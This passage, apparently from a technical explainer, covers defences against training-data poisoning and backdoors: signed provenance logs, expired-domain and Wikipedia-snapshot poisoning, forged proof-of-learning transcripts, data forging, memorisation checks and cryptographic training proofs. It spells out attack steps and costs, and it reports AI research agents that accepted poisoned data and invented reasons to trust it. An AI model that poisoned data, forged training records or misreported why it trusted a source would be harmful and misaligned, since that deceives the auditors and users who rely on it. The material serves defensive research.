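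If the developer committed to the shuffle seed before training, the auditor can also compare the regenerated order with the example identifiers recorded where the batches enter the model. The loader's own log is not enough, because whoever controls the loader can make it record one order and deliver another.

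## Recording and signing each transformation

Most of the checks so far compare something with a record, such as a file with its hash, a library with its version, or a shuffle with its seed. Someone who can change the data can often change the record too, so developers can sign the record of each step and store it where any later change will be detectable.

### A chain of records

For each step, the software hashes the input, records the code and settings, runs the step and hashes the output. Whoever is responsible for the step then adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing one character of the record makes it invalid. The record then goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

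Suppose the road-sign company does this for filtering, repair and rescaling. It hashes each photograph together with its distance and label, then hashes the list of hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole dataset. The table shortens each fingerprint, typically 64 characters long, to four.

| Step | Input hash | Code and settings | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3fa1 | Filter script, cut-off of three standard deviations | b702 |
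| Repair | b702 | Repair script, median | 5d9e |
| Rescaling | 5d9e | Image library, bilinear, 224 by 224 pixels | 90e7 |

After the repair step, someone with access to the disk replaces one photograph. When rescaling starts, the software hashes its input and gets c41b instead of 5d9e. The change must have happened between the two steps, and comparing the lists of hashes identifies the photograph.

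The attacker could try to hide this by changing the output hash in the repair record to c41b, but the signature would no longer match. With a stolen private key, the attacker could sign a new record, but the old one would still be in the log. In a simple log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An auditor who saved the latest hash would notice the change. If the attacker runs the log and nobody outside has saved a hash, the attacker can rewrite the log undetected.

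The software also has to make the comparison. If the rescaling script accepts whatever files it finds, the replaced photograph goes into the training data, and the mismatch goes unnoticed until somebody checks the log.

Now suppose that nobody touches the disk, but a driver uploads the trick photograph that shows a speed limit only after resizing. The photograph is already poisoned when the company computes the first hash, so every hash matches and every signature is valid, even though the final output hash, 90e7, is that of a poisoned dataset. If someone discovers the poison later, the records can still help identify the driver's account, the scaling method and every file made from the photograph.

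### Buying expired domains

Hashes are most clearly useful for datasets that publishers release as lists of web addresses. Image datasets often take this form because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher listed them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the resulting attack split-view poisoning because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

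The attacker's simplest route is to buy expired domains. The new owner can serve any picture at the listed addresses, though the captions in the list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues ranked expired domains that were for sale by the number of pictures per dollar. They estimated that about $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures, or roughly 41,000 pictures in the first and 75,000 in the second.

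Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but a new one can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

Changing much less than 0.01% of a training dataset can be enough to poison a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. They replaced only pictures hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. An attack that made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

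To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed pictures. Even so, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

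They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, only one of the larger domains had both a new owner and visibly different pictures, and that owner was a domain dealer showing advertisements.

### What hashes fix, and how often they raise false alarms

If the publisher hashes each picture when listing it, and the download software rejects any picture with a different hash, an attacker gains nothing by buying the domain later. In the original study, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes of the pictures, and both were collections of faces. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one script per dataset checked the hashes. The publishers of LAION-5B had also released hashes, but these covered the web address and caption, so a replaced picture would still have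 passed.

After the researchers contacted them, publishers added image hashes to six datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no such hashes.

Strict checking can reject many harmless pictures, because websites often compress, crop or resize them. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M pictures from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Rejecting the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, would have left a developer with only a third of the original dataset. The researchers found no attack on this dataset, so nearly all of these mismatches were probably false alarms.

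A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same after small changes to a picture, so checking it would reject fewer pictures with harmless changes. COYO-700M includes such hashes. However, they offer little protection against deliberate tampering, because an attacker can design a poisoned picture to produce the expected hash.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can also poison a dataset without controlling a website for long. Wikipedia asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do will contain it permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

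The attacker needs to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, which took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict the time $t_i$ for article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

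Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, and "prev" marks times from the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot reached an article 14 hours after it started, the new one probably will too. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

An attacker has to make an edit before the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to remove it. About 32% of removals took more than an hour. From the prediction errors and removal times, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

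These are estimates from past edits, because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. Edit limits and account blocks would probably stop anyone from poisoning millions of articles. But an attacker targeting only a few could try each one repeatedly, which the estimates do not include.

Hashing the snapshot would not help, because Wikipedia would compute the hash after the malicious edit. Wikipedia could instead visit articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to remove vandalism, the snapshot would have only about a one in ten chance of capturing a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators reverse 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead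 of five minutes would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five.

Both changes depend on someone noticing the edit. A false claim that looks reasonable to moderators would still get through. General web crawls have no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with, so a poisoned comment on an ordinary web page can enter a crawl with a valid hash.

### Whole files or individual rows

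A single hash for a table only detects that something changed, while row-level lineage identifies the affected rows and traces them through later steps. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) presents TensProv, a system that records which input rows each output row came from.

Suppose a filter keeps rows 1, 3 and 4 of a four-row table. TensProv stores the pairs (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 4), where the first number is the row's new position and the second its old one. For columns, it stores a string of ones and zeros, such as 10011 for a step that kept the first, fourth and fifth of five columns. An auditor can use the row pairs and column strings together to trace a single cell back to its source or find every later row that depends on a suspicious one.

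TensProv needed 10.44 MB to store the lineage of a five-step pipeline on 32,561 census records. An earlier system, which stored the history of every cell separately, needed 4,012 MB. Recording the lineage took TensProv less than two seconds in each of the three pipelines tested, and the queries on the census data took milliseconds. For a join of two tables with 2.4 and 2.6 million rows, its lineage took 14.58 MB. The earlier system could not process a join of that size.

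The row links are least informative for fitted steps. If a script fills a missing distance with the median, TensProv links the completed row only to its earlier version, not to the rows that determined the median, which are the ones an attacker would poison. For such steps, TensProv keeps a copy of the entire input, so an auditor could recompute the median with and without the suspicious rows.

TensProv is a debugging tool for developers. It keeps its lineage records in memory, doesn't sign them and has not been tested on poisoned data. A developer who wanted to use the records as evidence could save them to a file, then hash and sign that file like any other output.

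### Proving which code ran

A signature identifies who signed a record, but the signer may have run different code from what the record names. This is a particular problem when a company rents computers from someone else. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there.

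Atlas, developed at Intel Labs, handles a step as follows:

1. It hashes the input and checks the input's history in a log.
2. It runs the step inside the protected area and records the settings and operations.
3. It hashes the output and signs the record with a key generated by the trusted hardware. The record includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain.
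4. It adds the signed record to the log.

The log is a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing pairs until one hash remains. Changing any record changes this final hash. A user needs only about 20 hashes to verify that a particular record is in a log of a million.

Someone who receives the finished model, or a dataset partway through the pipeline, can then check it with a verification tool. The tool first verifies the signatures and compares the file's hash with a reference value. It then checks the attestation to see whether the expected software ran. Finally, it follows the chain back through the earlier steps, as far as the user requires.

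Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by fine-tuning two small language models. In performance tests they describe as preliminary, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, and saving earlier results cut verification time by up to half. They argue that Atlas addresses each threat they list, but they did not attack the prototype or report detection or false-alarm rates.

Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known weaknesses and that the log's operator is honest and holds the correct reference hashes. If a supplier registers a dataset that is already poisoned, the poisoned version becomes the reference. The design does not address physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from the hardware's behaviour.

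Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, are another gap in Atlas's protection. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, but the researchers say fuller coverage depends on newer hardware. They leave training across many protected machines to future work. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much overhead Atlas would add for a large language model.

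### Government guidance

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) advises organisations to keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. It also recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. The US National Security Agency published this guidance in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

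The guidance recommends that publishers of web address lists hash all the raw data and periodically download it again to look for changes. It also recommends that developers check the hashes when they download the data and discard anything that doesn't match. It does not mention how much harmless data this would remove. For Wikipedia and similar sources, it repeats the proposals by Carlini and colleagues for random order and a review period.

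Under the guidance, the organisation should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database. It should also store permanently altered copies of data, such as cropped pictures, as new entries. This rule doesn't cover temporary copies made during training, so a malicious augmentation library could poison a batch without leaving an entry.

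Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to hash. For these, the guidance suggests using a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. It advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. It describes filtering malicious data at web scale as a best-effort task and says that prescribing precise methods would be impractical. The guidance contains no tests of its own, and its figures for the cost of poisoning come from Carlini and colleagues.

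### Measured detection rates

Papers on provenance mostly report how much time and storage their systems need. A detection rate would add little for a plain hash check, because a good hash catches practically every change made after the first hash and none made before it. The false-alarm rate depends on the source, and the CC3M figure of 62% is the best evidence here for images on live websites. A company that checks its own stored files should see almost no false alarms, because nobody has a reason to crop or compress them.

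An auditor who has no trusted hash must judge a dataset by its apparent origin and content. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) measured how well AI research agents did this. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to find data on questions such as discrimination in hiring or the safety of self-driving cars, analyse it and write up a conclusion.

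The researchers took real datasets on five topics and made two poisoned versions of each, designed to support opposite conclusions. They added false rows, changed values or invented extra tables, and wrote misleading descriptions. They put the poisoned datasets in private storage on four data-sharing platforms and made them look public to the agents.

In 49.6% of the first 450 runs, the agents used the poisoned data without any warning or caveat. They flagged a problem in only 6.0%. They sometimes invented reasons to trust the data, such as a claim that the researchers had registered the study in advance.

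The second experiment tested two defences. One told the agent to act as a careful, critical scientist. The other added a five-part "provenance audit": look for publications that cite the dataset, check its downloads and other signs of popularity, look for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. Each condition had 150 runs.

| Result | No defence | Scientist instructions | Instructions and audit |
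|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged the poisoned data | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent used the poisoned data in its analysis | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |

With the audit, no run ended with the agent fully accepting the poisoned result. The agent flagged a problem in 77.3% of runs, and in about a quarter of those it blamed an error instead of deliberate manipulation. The audit wrongly rejected a genuine dataset in three runs, which the researchers report as a false-positive rate of 2.0%. This rate is per run, and an agent could look at several datasets in one run, so the rate per dataset may be lower.

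The audit checked no hashes or signatures. Its overall risk rating depended most on inconsistencies with other datasets, then on statistical anomalies, and less on citations and signs of popularity. An attacker could also fake popularity, since three of the four platforms count a dataset owner's own downloads. These results support examining the data more than they support keeping records of its origin.

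The setting also differs from model training, since the agents analysed data they had just downloaded and nobody trained a model on it. All the datasets were tables, and the poison had to change an overall trend to work, whereas a backdoor can work with a few hundred documents among millions without visibly changing any average. A training corpus may also have no comparable dataset to check against. The attacker did not adapt to the audit, and all the runs used versions of the same ten poisoned datasets. The 77.3% is encouraging for agents that retrieve data, but it is not an estimate of how often an audit would find poison in a training set.

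### Which attacks a record exposes

Detecting attacks on training data from these records depends mainly on whether the tampering happened before or after the first trustworthy hash. The table applies this distinction to attacks from earlier sections, assuming that someone checks the records and that the attacker controls neither the log nor the signing keys.

| Attack | What a check of the signed records would find |
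|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file on a disk or at an expired domain | A mismatch, if the original has a hash |
| An insider blanks out cells in a table | A mismatch, if someone hashed the full table first |
| Someone alters a library before the developer installs it | A mismatch with the supplier's hash |
| A supplier signs a malicious library | No mismatch; the record preserves the exact version |
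| A driver uploads a trick photograph | No mismatch; the record preserves the photograph's hash and source |
| A vandal edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No mismatch; the snapshot preserves the edit |
| An insider chooses a harmful shuffle seed | No mismatch; the record preserves the seed |
| A data loader delivers a different order from the one it logs | No mismatch, unless someone checks what the model received |

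A company can expose more attacks by making the first hash earlier. The road-sign app could hash and sign each photograph on the driver's phone, which would reveal any change made on the way to the company or on its upload server. The NSA guidance recommends a related technique called content credentials, which attaches to each file a signed record of its origin and edits. According to the guidance, this record can't establish whether the content is true. A driver who tampers with the sign before photographing it would still produce a correctly signed picture.

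## Checking that training followed the record

A data loader can log one order and deliver the data in another, and signed records alone can't reveal the mismatch. An auditor can test the log by repeating part of the training from it and checking whether this produces the same model.

### Repeating part of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) described a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted model owners to be able to prove that they had trained a model, and companies to be able to check training they had outsourced. Their training transcript contains:

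- checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at regular intervals
- the identifiers of the examples in every batch, in order
- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the model design and the learning rate

Suppose the road-sign company trains its model for 100 epochs and saves a checkpoint after each one. This divides the run into 100 segments of 30 updates. To check segment 40, the auditor loads checkpoint 39, fetches the logged photographs, verifies their hashes, performs the 30 updates in the logged order and compares the result with checkpoint 40. If the loader delivered the photographs in a different order during training, the result will differ from checkpoint 40. The auditor can check any segment without repeating the earlier ones, because each update depends only on the current state of the training run, the batch and the settings.

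The auditor also has to check the parameters the run started from. Jia and colleagues test whether they could have come from the declared random distribution. The parameters of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed this test after seven updates on average, so a trainer can't easily pass off a partly trained model as a new one. A run that starts from an existing model needs a transcript for that model too.

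The auditor should not use the company's own augmentation library or loss function when repeating the training. If that code is malicious, it would plant the same backdoor again, and the results would match.

### Rounding errors and the tolerance

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Software for graphics processors uses whichever method is fastest at the time, so the order of additions can change from one run to the next.

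Jia and colleagues measured the effect by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or 78,000 updates. They divided each error by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means that the repeat is no closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. Repeating one update gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 0.96, even with the same starting parameters and the same batches. The auditor therefore has to repeat short segments, start each from a saved checkpoint, and accept the result if

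$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $W_{t+k}$ is the checkpoint in the transcript, $W'_{t+k}$ is the auditor's version after $k$ updates, $d$ measures the distance between them and $\delta$ is the tolerance. If $\delta$ is too small, the auditor rejects honest trainers, and if it is too large, tampering can pass the check.

### The odds of checking the right segment

Suppose someone altered one of the 100 segments, and the auditor can afford to repeat ten. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance of including the altered one is 10%. If the attacker altered $m$ segments, the chance of checking at least one of them is

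$$1 - \binom{100-m}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10}$$

This gives a 67% chance of detection when ten segments are altered and a 95% chance when 25 are. Random checks work well against tampering that continues through much of the run, but an attacker who needs to alter only one epoch will usually go undetected.

Jia and colleagues instead check the segments in each epoch where the parameters moved furthest. They reason that honest updates tend to be small, while a fake history is likely to contain a jump. If an auditor applied this rule to the 100 segments, they would be certain to catch the altered one if its parameter change was among the ten largest, and would miss it otherwise.

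Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, point out that an attacker who knows the rule can decide which segments the auditor will check. For example, a trainer could declare a higher learning rate for ten honest segments, so that the parameters move further in those than in the altered one. An auditor who repeated the five segments with the largest changes and five random ones from the other 95 would still have a 5.3% chance of catching the altered segment. The auditor has to choose the random segments after the transcript is final, or the attacker can tamper with segments that nobody will check.

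### Forged transcripts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that the tolerance leaves room for an invented history. Their attacker has somebody else's finished model and wants a transcript that appears to show how to train it. Someone with a backdoored model could use the same method to give it a harmless past. The attacker proceeds as follows:

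1. Draw starting parameters from the proper random distribution, but put the largest values where the finished model has its largest values, and so on down. The start is then closer to the finished model and still passes the statistical test.
2. Invent checkpoints along the line from the start to the finished model, so close together that the gap between neighbours is smaller than the tolerance.
3. Take ordinary training images and alter them slightly until training on them hardly moves the model.

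When an auditor repeats one of these segments, training starts from an invented checkpoint and barely changes the weights, and the result is within the tolerance of the next checkpoint. The changes to the images were invisible in the samples that Zhang and colleagues printed.

With segments of 100 updates on CIFAR-10, an honest transcript had an error of 0.033. A simpler attack, which trained normally and then tried to reach the finished model in a single update, failed, with an error of 0.28. The invented history had smaller errors than the honest transcript on all four distance measures when it contained more than about 1,000 updates, and it took less time to produce than honest training when it contained fewer than about 4,000.

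Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who already knows the dataset can easily detect this forgery by checking the data, because the altered images won't match the originals. A company that published the hash of its dataset before training could not use this method later.

Fang and colleagues, who included most of the team behind the original method, found a second weakness. In tests on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had allowed an error of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between unrelated models, after 100 updates. When Fang and colleagues made both numbers about ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked. The auditor sets both numbers and so can prevent this attack, though this requires storing ten times as many checkpoints.

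However, Fang and colleagues then built attacks that needed less computation and worked with a range of settings. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how deep learning models train, including how rounding noise affects the path training takes.

### False batches between real checkpoints

A dishonest trainer can also keep the real checkpoints and change only the log of batches, which is called data forging. The trainer replaces a batch in the log with another that would have produced nearly the same gradient, and blames the remaining difference on rounding. Data forging would let the model train on poison while the log lists genuine images, whereas in the ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues the model trains on genuine images whose gradient imitates that of poison.

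Earlier researchers had argued that auditors could not tell these forgeries from rounding errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, saved a checkpoint after every update and measured how much the results varied when training was repeated honestly. The table gives approximate figures for LeNet-5, the smallest of their image classifiers, as plain distances between parameters after one update.

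| How the auditor repeats the update | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same type of graphics processor, fixed order of operations | 0 |
| Same type, normal settings | $10^{-8}$ |
| Different type, normal settings | $10^{-7}$ |
| Different type, fixed order of operations | $10^{-6}$ |
| Training with less precise numbers (bfloat16) | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |

When the attacker had to replace every example in a batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with two of the three number formats. With the third, a 16-bit format called bfloat16, it was about 100 times as large. An auditor who knows the honest error can therefore detect these forgeries easily.

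Replacing one example in a large batch is harder to detect. Depending on the example and the stage of training, the error ranged from about the size of the honest error to nearly 100,000 times as large. Forgeries came closest to passing with bfloat16, when the attacker replaced one example in a batch of 100. The attack works best on examples the model already handles well, because they contribute little to the gradient. A new poisoned example usually has a high loss, so it should be harder to hide, though Suliman and colleagues did not test poisoned examples.

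Setting the tolerance is difficult when the auditor lacks the trainer's hardware. An auditor who measured an error of $10^{-8}$ in an honest run on one processor and used that as the limit would reject an honest run on another processor with an error of $10^{-6}$. Some researchers had proposed accepting no error at all, which Suliman and colleagues consider realistic only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

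A developer who expects an audit could therefore fix the order of operations and keep the same type of processor available, but this doesn't always work. In tests by Jia and colleagues, fixing the order reduced the error for the whole ResNet-20 run only from 0.96 to 0.57, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50. The two studies used different models and software, so a developer has to test the exact configuration.

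Zhang and colleagues hid their forgery in the noise that builds up over 100 updates, while Suliman and colleagues checked one update at a time. Checking every update requires a copy of the model after each one, which would take far too much storage for a large language model.

### Testing what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less compute, needs no retraining and can cover every segment. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a document was in segment 12, the model's advantage on it should jump between checkpoints 11 and 12.

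They define a model's memorisation of a document $d$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where $W$ is a checkpoint. The auditor calculates how much $M$ rises during the segment for a sample of the documents logged there, and does the same for unseen documents. Invented checkpoints fail because the model never trained on the logged documents, so no jump appears. Joining two separate runs also leaves a trace, because the model after the join doesn't remember documents from before it.

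The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on web text for 18,000 updates, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 updates. Testing 1% of the documents took about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had one billion parameters. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

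**Omitted data.** The test can estimate how many of the logged documents the trainer left out. Missing documents would behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them would show a rise in $M$ as small as that of the lowest tenth of unseen documents. If only 1% of all the logged documents fall that low, at most about 10% of them can be missing. Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and the estimate distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training. The estimate is only an upper limit, so the auditor should repeat a suspicious segment before accusing anyone.

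**Added data.** The test can't detect documents missing from the log, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, but extra data can move the parameters further than usual. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment. Both additions caused a visible spike in the distance between checkpoints, and repeating the segment confirmed the mismatch.

These amounts are large compared with what a poisoner needs. A segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is nearly 25 million. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents with about 420,000 tokens in total gave a model a simple backdoor. That is less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

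An attacker can also combine tricks. If they leave out as much data as they add, the number of updates stays normal, which can remove the spike. The auditor then depends on the omission test. A trainer could also secretly lower the learning rate to make a large change look small. Choi and colleagues warn that such combinations may defeat checks that would catch each trick alone, but they did not test the combinations.

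### A true log of an unfair order

Replay can show that the model received the logged batches in the logged order, but not that the order was chosen fairly. Suppose a loader sorts the photographs by loss and logs that order. The auditor repeats a segment, gets the same parameters and accepts the transcript. All the ordering attacks described earlier would pass this check if the attacker logged the order accurately.

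To rule them out, the order must come from a random seed that nobody could choose. A complete protocol could work like this:

1. **Commit to the data.** The company fixes the list of examples, the code and the settings, and publishes a hash of them all.
2. **Draw the seed.** The company and the auditor each pick a random number and publish its hash. They then reveal the numbers and hash them together with the hash from step 1. The result is the seed, and neither side can steer it if the other picked its number at random.
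3. **Derive the order.** For each epoch, the software hashes the seed with the epoch's number and feeds the result into a published shuffling algorithm. It derives the starting parameters and the augmentation settings in the same way.
4. **Train and log.** The training code records the identifiers of the examples where they enter the model. It publishes the hash of each checkpoint immediately, so nobody can invent checkpoints later.
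5. **Compare the orders.** The auditor regenerates the order and compares all of it with the log. For 100 epochs of 960 photographs, that means 96,000 identifiers, which a computer can compare in moments.
6. **Replay.** The auditor picks random segments and repeats them.

Comparing the logged order with the fair order exposes a loader that used an unfair order and logged it. A loader that logged the fair order but used another would pass this comparison, but replaying part of the training exposes it if the auditor picks an affected segment.

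The company must commit to the data before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise an attacker who knew the shuffle could arrange the list so that, for example, the stop signs landed at the end of the epoch. The company could also restart training until it got a seed it liked, or refuse to reveal its number after seeing the auditor's. The log should therefore include every draw, and the company should have to explain each one it abandoned.

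Choi and colleagues specified part of this protocol. They calculate the seed as

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins the pieces together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the entire order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would explain the same finished model, which is what the seed is for.

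A trainer who must generate the data order from a seed can still try different seeds and choose among the resulting orders. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion orders, and changing a comma in one document before committing to the dataset allows 4.3 billion more. Even so, the trainer has almost no chance of finding a seed that sorts the road signs by label. Smaller biases are more realistic. The backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues uses the best of 300 random batches at each step. To match that for three particular batches, a trainer would have to try about 27 million seeds ($300^3$), and for five, about 2.4 trillion.

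Their statistical test of the order is also coarse. It takes documents logged in a segment and counts how many the model memorised more during that segment than it did the typical training document. If the log were wrong, about half would pass, and the chance of 17 or more out of 20 passing would be about 0.1%. The test can show that documents were in the right segment, but only replay can check their order within it.

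| Part of the protocol | What researchers have built or tested |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the dataset | Working systems, including those in the previous section |
| Seed that nobody controls | Not part of any of the training checks described here |
| Order derived from a seed | Choi and colleagues specify it; a fine-tuning system described below uses it |
| Order compared with what the model received | By segment, with the memorisation test; by batch, in the same fine-tuning system |
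| Replay of segments | Tested on image classifiers and small language models |

None of these studies ran the whole protocol against an attacker who controlled the order.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay requires the company to show an auditor its data, code and model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it quickly without seeing the private inputs. The proof also covers every segment of training, but it takes a long time to produce. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one update of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving 78,000 updates, the number in the ResNet-20 run, would take more than two years.

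*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) reduces the work of proving how a model was trained by using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices alongside them. The proof only has to cover changes to those matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA at rank 8 (a measure of the matrices' size) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

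Before training, the company publishes hashes of the dataset, the original model and the settings. The proof then shows that every batch came from that dataset, every update followed the declared method within stated rounding limits, and each update started where the previous one ended. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed.

The company can also publish the shuffle seed, so the auditor can regenerate every batch and compare it with the one in the proof. The paper does not require the seed to be drawn by a process that neither side controls, so the company could still choose a seed that suits it. Alternatively, the company can keep private which examples it selected and prove only that they came from the dataset. Proving then takes 6.4% longer, and the auditor cannot regenerate the order.

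On a server with several large GPUs, proving one update with texts of up to 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was about 4 MB, and a laptop checked it in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof uses less precise arithmetic than normal training, which raised the fine-tuned models' perplexity by 2% to 3%.

The paper does not name the model or give its size, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for any particular model. It also describes an epoch as 10,000 updates, although its main dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would need only about 3,100. Proving an epoch one update at a time would take about 15 hours for 3,100 updates and 47 hours for 10,000. This is practical for some fine-tuning, but the method does not cover pre-training, where every parameter changes.

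*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) handles larger models by proving a finished model's loss on chosen texts instead of proving the training. The company commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For the operations measured, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

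The proof shows only how the model behaves on the auditor's texts and gives no information about the training data or their order. A backdoored model would pass unless those texts included the trigger. Proofs of fine-tuning, like signed records, stay valid if the dataset was already poisoned. They also stay valid if the original model already had a backdoor.

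## Investigating suspected poisoning

Investigators may suspect that a dataset is poisoned, perhaps because its supplier has had a break-in. They may also suspect poisoning because a finished model misbehaves, for example by reading a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

Investigating a suspect dataset or model depends on what the company kept. To examine a dataset, investigators need the data as they arrived, the output of each preprocessing step, the source of each example and, ideally, similar data they have good reason to trust. To examine a model, they need the exact input it mishandled, its answer, the model itself, and its training data and code. Saved checkpoints also help, because some tracing methods use them. The company should store the input as it arrived, because a manipulated photograph no longer shows how the attack worked once the software has shrunk it.

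### Comparing a suspicious dataset with a clean one

Esfandiari and colleagues developed a statistical test that compares a suspicious dataset with one known to be clean. The investigator trains a model on each dataset and runs both models on the same image. Each model scores every possible label by the share of reference examples that look at least as odd as the image would with that label. A label is plausible if its score is above a threshold $\epsilon$. The test flags the image if no label is plausible under both models.

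Suppose the image is a stop sign with a yellow sticker and the threshold is 0.05.

| Label | Score, clean data | Score, suspicious data | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Give way | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.02, so the models have no plausible label in common and the test flags the image.

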